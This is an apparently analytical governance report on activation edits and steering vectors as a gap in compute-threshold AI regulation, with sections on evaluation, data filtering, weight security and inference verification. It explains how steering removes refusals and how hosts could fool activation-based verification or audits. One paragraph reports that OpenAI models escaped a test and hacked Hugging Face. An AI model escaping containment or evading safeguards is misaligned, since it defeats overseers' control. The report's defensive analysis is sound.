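Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort the capability gains that come from outside the base model and its standard post-training. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and the rest at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They describe three main kinds:

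- Inference gain comes from spending more computation on each task, for instance by letting a model reason for longer or try several times.
- Systems gain comes from what someone builds around or adds to a finished model, such as tools, elaborate prompts, teams of models, or fine-tuning for a narrow use.
- Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers did not have, such as classified data or special hardware.

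Goemans and colleagues do not mention activation edits, but a fixed vector fits best under their category of systems gain, since it is an inexpensive addition to a finished model that anyone can copy once it exists. The category also usefully includes narrow fine-tuning, so it covers the vector whether an engineer adds it at run time or saves it in the weights file as a bias.

A live donor resembles inference gain because it adds computation to every token, but it is closer to asset gain if the donor is a restricted model that the recipient's developer could never have tested with. The difference matters when estimating how much capability a donor could add, because a donor can supply knowledge the recipient lacks, while longer reasoning only makes better use of what the model already has.

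| Source of the gain | Rough equivalent in training compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed direction from another model | 2.6 to 4.3 times | Two Qwen3 models on one mathematics benchmark |
| Ten times more computation at run time | 3 to 10 times | Estimates cited by Ord |
| Post-training enhancements in general | 5 to 20 times | Estimates cited by Heim and Koessler |
| Ordinary post-training of Qwen3-4B | About 28 times | The same curve as the first row |
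| Specialised datasets | Up to 1,000 times | Research cited by Goemans and colleagues |

The rows come from different tasks and methods, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The figure for specialised datasets comes from a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues and probably applies only to narrow tasks. Still, a large gain from new information is consistent with small vectors being able to hold very little of it.

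### Longer reasoning

The best evidence on large gains from sources other than pre-training concerns reasoning at run time. Ord's rule of thumb treats a tenfold increase in run-time compute as equivalent to about a fivefold increase in training compute (0.7 of an order of magnitude). By that rule, the Qwen3 models would gain as much from reasoning four to eight times longer as they did from edited activations.

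Some small models have gained much more than this. Goemans and colleagues cite a method that has a model write many solutions and repeatedly combine them into better ones. It brought Qwen3-4B to about the level of larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. They also cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi cites DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, roughly a third of the EU threshold.

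These examples combine run-time computation with training that taught the model to use it, and the effects of the two are hard to separate. Giving an older model thousands of times more computation may achieve little, because with many techniques, extra computation eventually stops helping. Ord expects this limit to rise as companies improve their methods, and mentions that OpenAI demonstrated o3 using 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model. Longer reasoning helps most where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, or where a task takes people a long time.

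Part of the gain from activation edits may come from extra computation at inference. A vector that stops a model from finishing too early makes it write more tokens, each of which takes computation. Crediting the whole improvement to the vector and then adding the benefit of longer answers would count some of it twice. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing edited and unedited models that write the same number of tokens.

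### Tools and distillation

Systems gains are harder to express as a single factor because they depend on the task and on how well the system is designed. Google's Big Sleep, for example, combines a language model with a code browser and a debugger. According to Goemans and colleagues, it was the first agent based on a language model to discover a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. Several groups outside the large companies have built similar systems. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and used it for espionage.

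Tools let a model do things that no steering vector could make it do alone. A model with a debugger can run a program, see where it fails and try again, which gives it information from outside its weights. A steering vector might make the model more persistent, but it cannot provide the results of running the program.

Distillation also appears to transfer more capability than steering. In the hybrid experiments, steering recovered little of what models had gained from a stronger model's solutions. Caparelli Piochi treats distillation as a separate weakness of compute thresholds, because a smaller model can gain abilities from a larger one without extra computation at run time. The larger model can be switched off after distillation, unlike a live donor.

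### Leading models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish indicated that compute thresholds can miss leading models that nobody has edited. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. These included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research.

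According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish later clarified that the figures include post-training. If so, leaving out reinforcement learning does not explain the low totals. A reply to the post pointed out that "most" allows exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be above 10^26. California's threshold may therefore still catch the strongest Claude models while missing others that were at or near the frontier when they came out.

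The number matters because 10^26 is the threshold in California's SB 53. Anthropic supported that law and called the figure a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, the EU's figure. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, since it believes it trains models more efficiently. Companies usually have an interest in keeping their own models outside a rule, so the recommendation makes the statement more credible.

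Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's models escaped from a test in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53, the state's AI safety law, did not cover the hack. McCandlish blamed this on the law's reliance on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it.

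Pre-training loss, another measure that AI companies have proposed, would also miss later gains. It measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies base common limits partly on it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Adding a steering vector afterwards would not change it either.

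### A separate blind spot, or part of a larger one?

Activation edits do differ from the other gains in some ways. Ord argues that reliance on longer reasoning makes open-weight models less dangerous, because their users must pay for the computation. A fixed vector, by contrast, makes a downloaded or stolen copy more useful at almost no extra cost.

Vectors are also harder to notice. Goemans and colleagues discuss whether cloud companies could detect misuse from unusual patterns of computation, and have doubts even about detecting long reasoning. Adding a fixed vector would hardly change the pattern unless it made the answers longer. Activation edits are a separate problem for a host trying to work out why a model has stopped refusing requests.

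The case for treating activation edits separately is weaker when the question is how capable a model can become. Training thresholds already miss gains from reasoning, tools, distillation and better algorithms, most of which are probably larger than the gains from activation edits. McCandlish's statement concerns frontier models that were below California's threshold before anyone edited them. A regulator who closed the gap only for activation edits would change very little, because almost anyone with enough access to steer a model could use one of the other methods instead.

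Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model still limits what any enhancement can achieve. Most of the impressive results from tools and longer reasoning used models at or near the frontier. The objection applies especially to a fixed vector, which depends on the base model even more than a tool does because it mainly selects among things the model can already do.

They reply that the base models keep improving. As models that anyone can download become more capable, more people can reach a dangerous level with the same modest enhancement. Better algorithms speed this up by producing more capable models with the same training compute. An edit worth a factor of three may be harmless in a model trained with 10^24 FLOP today, but could be much more serious in one trained with the same compute a few years from now.

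## Controls before release: capability tests, data filtering and weight security

Counting compute does not detect an activation edit, but a developer can take other steps before releasing a model. It can test how capable the model becomes when someone edits it, leave hazardous material out of the training data so that an edit has less hazardous knowledge to bring out, or guard the weights so that outsiders cannot make the edit. The standard for each control is whether it would have caught or prevented the edit.

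### What a capability test should look for

Large developers test whether a new model could help with things like cyberattacks or biological weapons. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the work of getting the model to show the most it can do. Nobody can find that limit, because there is always another tool or prompt to try. According to Goemans and colleagues, developers are therefore increasingly asking the narrower question of what an actor with given resources could get out of the model in a given time.

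Whether a capability test should include activation edits depends on who might misuse the model and what access they would have. If the model is closed and the actor is an ordinary customer, testing with prompts and tools is enough. Edits matter only if the company is also worried about its own staff or people who might steal the weights. If the weights will be public, a hobbyist with one graphics processor can make a steering vector or fine-tune the model in a weekend, so a test that uses only prompts would underestimate what even a hobbyist could do.

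A tester could add edits to an ordinary capability test as follows:

1. Take the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and find the best prompt and tools for the task.
2. Set aside half of the test questions for the final score.
3. Using the other half, fine-tune the model lightly on good answers. Separately, make steering vectors and try them at several layers and strengths.
4. Try the best vectors together with the best prompt, and on the fine-tuned model.
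5. Run the most promising combination on the questions set aside in step 2.

The second step guards against luck. Suppose a model averages 50% on a 100-question test. Its score would vary by about five points from run to run by chance, so the best of 15 runs would be about nine points too high on average, even if none of the edits had any effect. Fifteen runs is realistic because Hundia and colleagues' shortcut leaves three layers to try, and they used five strengths.

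Even a careful test covers only the methods that exist when it is run. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) therefore requires a safety margin that allows for insufficient elicitation and for capability improvements after the assessment. In the UNLOCK experiments, for example, the best transferred direction raised Qwen3-14B's score on one mathematics benchmark to 3.5 points above that of its post-trained version, so a tester who had measured only the post-trained version would have needed a margin of at least 3.5 points.

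No comparable figure exists for dangerous tasks. Goemans and colleagues think that developers can forecast the gains from longer reasoning fairly well, because these follow regular trends, but that improvements to finished models are harder to extrapolate. Any margin testers leave for future activation edits is therefore mostly a guess, though they could improve it by recording how much capability each new method adds to old models.

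### What developers have agreed to do

Independent experts drafted the EU code, and signing it is voluntary. Regulators will presume that signatories who follow the code comply with the AI Act, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls a strong incentive to sign. The code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, so these rules don't require anyone to test the 14-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, with or without a vector, unless the Commission designates it as having systemic risk.

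For the models it covers, the chapter defines elicitation broadly. The web edition, Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, describes it as technical work to "systematically enhance a model's capabilities" so that testers can measure their full range. Activation edits fit that definition. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the detailed requirements, which are in an appendix. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods and match what potential misusers could do. The examples include fine-tuning, tools, prompts and extra run-time computation, but not activation edits. A company could probably leave edits out by arguing that fine-tuning was stronger.

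The same document compares eight companies' practices as of November 2025. The measures it lists for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and five attempts per question in some tests on weapons. Both measures give the model more computation at run time without editing its activations.

Outside evaluators need more than a chat window to test an edit. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the code's examples of adequate access before release, which include activations, gradients (which show how changing each number in the model would affect the output) and the model version with the fewest safeguards. A company does not need outside evaluators if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it cannot find any after reasonable efforts.

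It is unclear whether "access to activations" includes permission to change them. An evaluator who can only read activations can compute a steering vector but cannot test its effect. The European Commission's code requires less access after release. The company must then give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its least safeguarded version and any written reasoning, but it can do so through an ordinary interface, which would not let them edit activations.

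The retesting duties come closer to catching an activation edit, because they have no compute threshold. A signatory must update its risk report, and repeat the full assessment behind it, when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Future of Life Institute's edition gives examples of such grounds:

- a material change in the model's capabilities, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more run-time computation;
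- a material improvement in the methods for evaluating models;
- a serious incident involving the model or a similar one.

A company must finish the new assessment before releasing a version of the model with a steering vector that materially changes its capabilities. If someone outside the company publishes a powerful vector, the company must reassess the model within a reasonable time of learning about it. Companies must also watch for such developments, and the code suggests monitoring software repositories and public forums. For their most capable models, signatories must update the report at least every six months unless an exception applies, for example because the model's capabilities haven't changed.

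Retesting helps most with closed models, where the company can add safeguards or withdraw the model. If the weights are public, a new test can show that the model is dangerous, but the company cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded.

The EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules, can also check how hard a company tried to elicit a model's capabilities, because each risk report must explain the testers' methods and include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. California's SB 53 leaves more to companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as trusting them to design their own risk practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. Under such laws, a company tests activation edits only if its own framework calls for it or a government verifier asks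 why it hasn't.

### Does fine-tuning already set the limit?

Adding a constant vector to a model's activations amounts to changing a bias, so the best possible fine-tune that includes biases must be at least as good as the best possible fixed vector. If testers already fine-tune the model, testing activation edits as well may therefore seem redundant.

Testers have limited time and examples, so they never find the best possible fine-tune. The experiments suggest this matters only a little. Trained vectors usually came close to full fine-tuning and occasionally beat it by about a point, and Adila and colleagues gained up to 3.8% by training weights and edits together. A reasonable safety margin would cover differences of that size.

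The argument is weaker for models trained to resist tampering, because a defence that blocks fine-tuning may not block steering, or the reverse. A tester who tried only one method could mistake a defence against that method for a lack of ability. The argument fails when a live donor model supplies the activations, because fine-tuning on a tester's examples does not show what the model could do with the donor's knowledge, unless the examples happen to contain that knowledge.

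The objection is therefore mostly right for fixed vectors, provided that the tester fine-tunes the model competently. Activation edits are still a useful second check.

### Leaving the knowledge out

In data filtering, the developer removes hazardous text from the data before training, so that the model never learns the hazardous knowledge. Until recently, it was unclear how well this would withstand deliberate attempts to put the knowledge back.

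For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model from scratch. Their strongest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the pre-training documents. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but scored no better than chance on the harder version of a test of biothreat-related knowledge. When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text the filter had removed, the models resisted relearning the material for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

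In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, since their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the equivalent was about one thirtieth of the compute.

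In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined document filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. An attacker then needed about 20 times as much medical text to undo the protection in a 1-billion-parameter model.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences. The researchers, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, left viral proteins out of the training data. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model.

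The table shows how much fine-tuning it took to undo the effect of each filter. The compute figures for language models are based on the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

| Study | Model | Fine-tuning data | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Up to 305 million tokens | 1.3 × 10^19 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering only | 1 billion parameters | 0.10 million tokens | 6 × 10^14 |
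| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | 1 billion parameters | 2.09 million tokens | 1.3 × 10^16 |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion parameters | Up to 1.4 billion tokens | 1.4 to 2.4 × 10^19 |

The studies define recovery differently, so the rows can't be used to rank the filters. Glarou and Jaggi, for example, measured only when a model caught up at predicting medical research papers, which is very different from practising medicine. But every figure is tiny compared with the thresholds in the rules. Fine-tuning O'Brien and colleagues' model took about 1/1,800 of its original training compute, far below the EU's one-third criterion. Undoing Glarou and Jaggi's suppression took about as much compute as extracting one steering vector from the 14-billion-parameter model.

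Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would also cost less than $100. This estimate holds only if the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a language model. The filter is a bigger obstacle to someone who lacks both.

### Would filtering stop an edit?

O'Brien and colleagues tested something close to a fixed activation edit. They used 32 questions to train changes to the activations at five layers, looking for changes that would also make the model answer other questions correctly. This worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but failed when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

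They suspect that the edit taught the model how to guess on multiple-choice tests. This is plausible, because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original benchmark, compared with 25% for random guessing. If they are right, the edit did not restore the missing knowledge. But this was only one kind of edit, trained on only 32 questions.

The theory also suggests that filtering should stop most fixed vectors, since a vector made from a model's own activations cannot supply facts the model never learned. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still tell medical words from other words but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, so a filtered model may have no direction for a narrow subject. This is an inference, because they did not try to steer the models. A vector made elsewhere could still carry a short missing fact, such as a single number.

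A live donor could probably get past the filter by supplying hazardous knowledge that the filtered model lacks, though again the evidence is indirect. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on 1,000 questions when given passages that contained the answers, so they could use knowledge they lacked. In the cache-sharing experiments, models also used evidence that they received as another model's internal state. But Rathi and Radford's filtered models almost always misused medical terms even when the prompt included them, so very thorough filtering might leave a model unable to use what the donor sends.

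O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can look up harmful information with a search tool, a person could look it up without the model. Similarly, someone who runs a donor model can ask it for the information directly.

Filtering is also much better suited to facts than to skills. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists offensive hacking as a difficult case because it overlaps heavily with defensive security. The paper also leaves open whether models can learn dangerous abilities from harmless data. A developer could hardly filter out careful reasoning, which the most successful steering vectors seem to bring out. So filtering mostly removes things that a fixed vector could not have added.

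Data filtering helps against activation edits mainly by limiting the damage from removing refusals. Steering can often stop a model from refusing, but a model trained on filtered data has less hazardous knowledge to output. Outsiders often cannot judge how much less, because developers' published model descriptions frequently omit how much data they filtered.

### Unlearning and training against edits

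Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge after training. One common method, RMU, trains the model so that hazardous text produces random-looking activations, while its activations on other text stay the same. This makes the model much worse at the subject, but fine-tuning quickly reverses the effect. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing RMU took one-thirteenth as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing token removal.

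Circuit breaking, a related method, disrupts the model's processing of hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text undid it. But unlike filtering, it made hazardous information hard for the model to use even when the prompt supplied it. Combining circuit breaking with filtering also made the model more resistant to edits of its activations. No combination they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

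Developers can also train a model to resist edits by altering its activations during training and rewarding it for still behaving well. Sharma and Trivedi did this with activations from an earlier version of the same model, which can otherwise make a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusal rate rose from 54.8% to 95.4% on harmful requests in a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that it had not seen.

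This is a large improvement, but the training changes what the model will do without removing its knowledge. A different edit might get past the training, as steering did with the tamper-resistant model that Mishra and colleagues tested. Training against edits is therefore a good extra safeguard for a closed model, but a weak one for a model that people can attack on their own computers for as long as they like.

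### Guarding the weights

Securing a closed model's weights also prevents outsiders from editing its activations on their own. Without a copy of the weights, they can make an edit only through the host's services or staff.

The European Commission's code requires signatories to protect their models against outside attackers and insiders. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the rules on insiders include background checks for staff who could read or change unreleased parameters "or their managing systems". If that phrase covers the software that serves the model, the checks also apply to an employee who could add a steering vector without changing the weights file.

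These duties end once a developer makes the weights public. They also do not apply to a closed model that is less capable than some model already available for download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. Both exceptions make sense for preventing theft, but they mean that weight security does nothing about edits to open-weight models, which are the easiest to edit.

A steering vector could leak from a company, and whether the rules protect it depends on their wording. A vector made by subtracting average activations is probably not a model parameter, but the Future of Life Institute's edition of the code defines weight theft to include the transfer of "associated assets". That phrase could well cover a vector stored with the model, though the glossary does not define it. A 10 KB vector file would be much harder to keep from leaking than 28 GB of weights, because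 an employee could email it.

A stolen vector is usually of little use without the model it came from. To transfer it to an unrelated model with a method like UNLOCK, the thief would also need the original model's activations on a shared set of questions. But if a company built its closed model from an open-weight one, the vector might work directly in the open-weight model, although transfer between closely related models has been unreliable.

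If someone makes a vector for an open-weight model and publishes it, there is no theft for weight security to prevent.

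## Controls where models run: hosts, verification and duties on systems

Someone has to apply an activation edit while the model is running, so whoever operates the machines is best placed to notice or prevent it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, lists twenty ways to govern models at this stage. Six monitor what a system does, seven verify that reports about it are true, and seven restrict what it can do. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated each on a four-point scale:

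- Currently deployable: a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially.
- Near-term: the technology exists, but putting it to this use would take two to three years.
- Requires R&D: important parts are missing and may take five to ten years.
- Speculative: nothing beyond an academic idea exists.

Fifteen of the twenty controls are in the top category, including token counts, request tracing, output filters and rate limits. The evidence comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon documentation. A second rater checked seven of the ratings, agreed with five, and was one step more cautious on the other two. The bar for the top category is also fairly low, since a billing system that counts tokens qualifies even though it wasn't designed to detect dishonest hosts.

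Ansari therefore also asks whom each mechanism would stop. Thirteen of the twenty are adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, but none is adequate against a state that runs the model on its own machines. Seventeen fail outright against such a state, because it can ignore every provider's meters, filters and quotas. The other three (secure hardware, signatures on tool calls, and rate limits) offer partial protection.

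### Which mechanisms would notice an edit

Ansari's test cases include fine-tuning but not activation edits, which raise a similar problem. Someone who changes the model can remove its trained refusals, so Ansari has more hope for checks on which model is running.

Most of the fifteen deployable mechanisms would not detect an activation edit. Adding a fixed vector uses no extra tokens unless it makes answers longer. Tracing a request identifies the customer but not what the host did to the activations. An output filter might block a harmful answer, but it would not reveal that an edit produced it.

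Secure hardware is more promising. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer that signs a statement identifying the code it is running. If that code includes the steering software, an auditor can see it. But if the software loads vectors later as ordinary data, the statement has to cover that data too. Ansari rates this mechanism near-term because cloud companies already sell the hardware but do not offer it through their main model services.

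A related proposal would attach a certificate to every answer that links the answer to the input, the weights and the hardware configuration. A certificate for the weights alone would not reveal an activation edit.

Cryptographic proofs could show, without revealing the weights, that a specified calculation produced an answer, but they are currently far too slow. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

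Published capability test reports could also reveal an edit if the model in use scores differently from the one its developer tested. Ansari rates these reports as adequate against people who fine-tune models, but doubts that rating because a dishonest host could test one model and serve another.

### Why the answers alone are not enough

An outsider could try to detect an edit by sending questions and studying the replies. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes such an audit, which needs only the returned text and no help from the host. It can help catch a host that has secretly switched to a cheaper model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out that nothing in an ordinary exchange with a host proves which model answered.

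In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026) proves a limit on what such audits can establish. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and the host wants 80% and 20%. The host can add the logarithm of 0.8/0.6, about 0.29, to A's score and the logarithm of 0.2/0.4, about −0.69, to B's. The softmax function then gives exactly 80% and 20%. Another host could get the same probabilities by training a different model, and an auditor could not tell the two apart, however many questions they asked.

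The proof covers edits to the final scores. Camargo extends the idea more loosely to activation edits, hidden prompts and other changes. An auditor may be able to show that a service has changed, but needs more access to find out how it changed.

### Rerunning a sample of the answers

Inference verification provides some of that access. A trusted party reruns a sample of requests on a reference copy of the model and checks whether the host's answers are consistent with the copy's. Exact comparison rarely works, because rounding varies with the chip and batch size. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of the same prompt gave 80 different answers, even though the model always picked the most likely token.

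Their main method, Token-DiFR, gets around this by fixing the random numbers that the software uses to choose tokens:

1. The host and the verifier agree on the weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and random seed.
2. The host answers requests as usual and keeps the prompts and answers.
3. The verifier picks some of them and feeds each prompt, together with its answer, through the reference model. One pass gives the model's scores at every position.
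4. At each position, the verifier adds the random numbers that the seed produces and finds the token with the highest total.
5. If the host chose a different token, the verifier records how far its total was behind. It averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs.

Suppose the reference model scores "yes" at 3.0 and "no" at 1.0, and the seed adds 0.2 and 0.5. The totals are 3.2 and 1.5, so an honest host outputs "yes". If a steering vector raises the score for "no" by 3, its total becomes 4.5 and the host outputs "no". The verifier compares the two reference totals and records a gap of 1.7. Rounding differences usually change the choice only when two totals are nearly equal.

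When the host ran the model unaltered, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method almost perfectly detected 4-bit compression of the weights within 300 tokens, and a subtler compression of the attention cache within roughly 1,000 to 5,000. The host sends no extra data. At a few dollars per million tokens, checking 5,000 tokens costs a cent or two.

Karvonen and colleagues also compared activations directly. The host multiplies its activations by a shared random matrix, which compresses thousands of numbers into a few, and sends the result. The verifier does the same with the reference model and measures the distance between the two results. This method, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. For the subtler compression, near-perfect detection required 0.3 to 7.25 bytes of extra data per token, depending on the model and the chips.

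A dishonest host could hide activation edits from a check that compares activations. It could write an answer with the edited model, run the finished text through the unedited model, and send the activations from that second run. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but argue that the extra run removes the incentive to cheat, since it uses the computation the host wanted to save. That argument works for a host trying to cut costs, but a host that wants a more capable model, or one that doesn't refuse, may accept the extra computation. The token comparison is harder to cheat because it checks how the host chose each word.

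### Edits that could slip through

Karvonen and colleagues tested compression, wrong settings and simulated bugs, but not steering. An edit that changes the model's wording throughout should be easier to catch than slight compression, but one that matters at only one or two tokens could be harder.

Sinii and colleagues' last-layer vector, which mainly made answers begin with "To", might pass verification. The verifier feeds the host's own text into the unedited reference model, so once "To" is there, most of the later tokens may well match what that model would produce. A 1,000-token answer might then contain one suspicious token, while an honest answer can contain up to 20 harmless mismatches. A verifier would notice the pattern if they thought to compare the first tokens of many answers.

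The method had mixed results on simulated bugs. In Llama 3.1 8B, it caught a bug that made the software ignore the model's scores at 1% of tokens and pick at random from the top few. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, running on a mixture of chips, the simple average missed the mildest version of the bug, but giving more weight to rare, large gaps let the method detect it.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes checking only parts of a model. The host records the activations at the start and end of each block of layers, and the customer recomputes selected blocks on secure hardware. An edit inside one layer would cause a mismatch only in the block containing that layer, because later blocks correctly process the altered activations they receive. With ten blocks and one random check per request, the customer would have a 10% chance of catching an edit on each request, or a 96% chance of catching at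 least one over 30 requests if the host edited every one.

### Who picks the sample

Random checks are cheap when cheating is common. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, calculate the number of audited requests needed as

N = log(η) / log(1 − αd)

Here α is the share of requests on which the host cheats, d is the chance that an audit of such a request detects the cheating, and η is the acceptable chance that every audit misses it. With α = 10%, d = 1% and η = 5%, about 3,000 audits are enough. The system slows the service by about 1%, compared with about 20% for secure hardware. The model's owner first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model, so nobody can swap the reference model later undetected. The auditor never sees the weights.

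Guo and colleagues assume that a host cheats to save money, and they exclude attacks that increase the amount of computation. Someone steering a model towards a dangerous task might do so for only one customer. If the edit affects one request in 10,000, the same formula gives about 3 million audits. Worse, the auditor in their scheme poses as an ordinary customer, so a host that steers only for a particular account would never steer for the auditor. The auditor needs to choose which requests to check from a complete record of real ones, which brings back the privacy problems that commercial hosts want to avoid.

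Karvonen and colleagues' methods also require the verifier to have the reference weights, so anyone can check a host that serves an open-weight model, but only the developer or somebody it trusts can check a closed one. Customers can already test hosts of open models by asking them to pick the most likely token every time. This test needs no shared seed, but a dishonest host could behave well on those requests and cheat on the rest.

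### When the host declares the edited model

All these checks compare a run with its declared specification. If the host includes a steering vector in that specification, the verifier loads the same vector and the run passes, even if the edited model helps people make weapons.

The check is still useful because a host that declares the vector gives testers the exact configuration to test, and a host that omits it risks discovery. Verification cannot show whether the declared configuration is acceptable, so someone must decide that. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which covers checking whole data centres, explicitly leaves this question to regulation.

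Camargo proposes a deployment manifest with a separate cryptographic fingerprint for each part of a service, including the weights, hidden instructions, activation edits and sampling settings. Authorised auditors could check whether anything had changed since the last safety test, and the host wouldn't have to publish its vectors. If the fingerprint for activation edits changed, the host would have to explain why, even if the weights were the same.

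### What hosts could have to do

Caparelli Piochi proposes that hosts declare the maximum amount of reasoning a model can do on each request, backed by signed specifications and logs that auditors can use. The proposal is about longer reasoning, but the same declaration could also list permitted activation edits. Caparelli Piochi thinks regulators could add such requirements to the EU code of practice as technical annexes, without waiting for a research breakthrough.

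A log of edits would take little storage. The host could store each vector once and attach a 32-byte fingerprint of it to every request that used it. At a billion such requests a day, the fingerprints would take up 32 GB daily, about as much as one copy of the weights of the 14-billion-parameter model. Investigators could then find out which customer used a vector, if the host kept the log long enough. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default and Google keeps its standard logs for 90, so an investigation that started later might find nothing.

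A host could also restrict who may edit activations. All four companies in Ansari's survey already control which customers and staff can use which models. A host that offers steering could check customers' identities before letting them upload their own vectors, and let anyone use preset harmless ones. Checking these customers would help more than checking ordinary customers, who can only send text.

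Customer checks are limited because a customer rejected by one company can go to another. Goemans and colleagues also note the objection that such checks by cloud companies conflict with privacy rules. They think monitoring works best when several signals coincide, such as when a filter flags dangerous content, computation rises sharply, and nothing about the customer explains either. A fixed vector would often trigger only the content filter.

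Hosts also have to guard against unauthorized steering by intruders and their own staff. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations. The best one detected 95.5% of the vectors, including ones for concepts it had not seen in training, and raised no false alarms on unedited inputs. Hosts might be able to use this to detect tampering, but the trained models were easier to steer than the originals. An intruder who controlled the serving software could probably also suppress the warning.

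### What the hardware can reveal

A company that only rents out machines knows less than a model's host. It can see how many chips a customer uses, how much power they draw and how much data moves between them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the best classifiers identify AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Nobody has systematically tested them against customers who try to disguise their work.

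Even a perfect training detector would miss most activation edits, because extracting a vector looks like ordinary use and adding one takes hardly any extra computation. Proposed on-chip meters for counting operations have the same problem, and they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes limiting the data that can flow in and out of a group of chips, so that the chips can be used to run a model but not to contribute efficiently to a larger training run. These limits would not prevent someone from using a steering vector that is already loaded, because that requires no outside connection.

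A live donor is more visible because running a second model can double the computation. If the donor is on other machines, it also has to send about 10 KB per token for each edited layer, thousands of times the size of the token itself. Devices that sample the traffic between servers, one of the layers of checks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), might detect this extra traffic.

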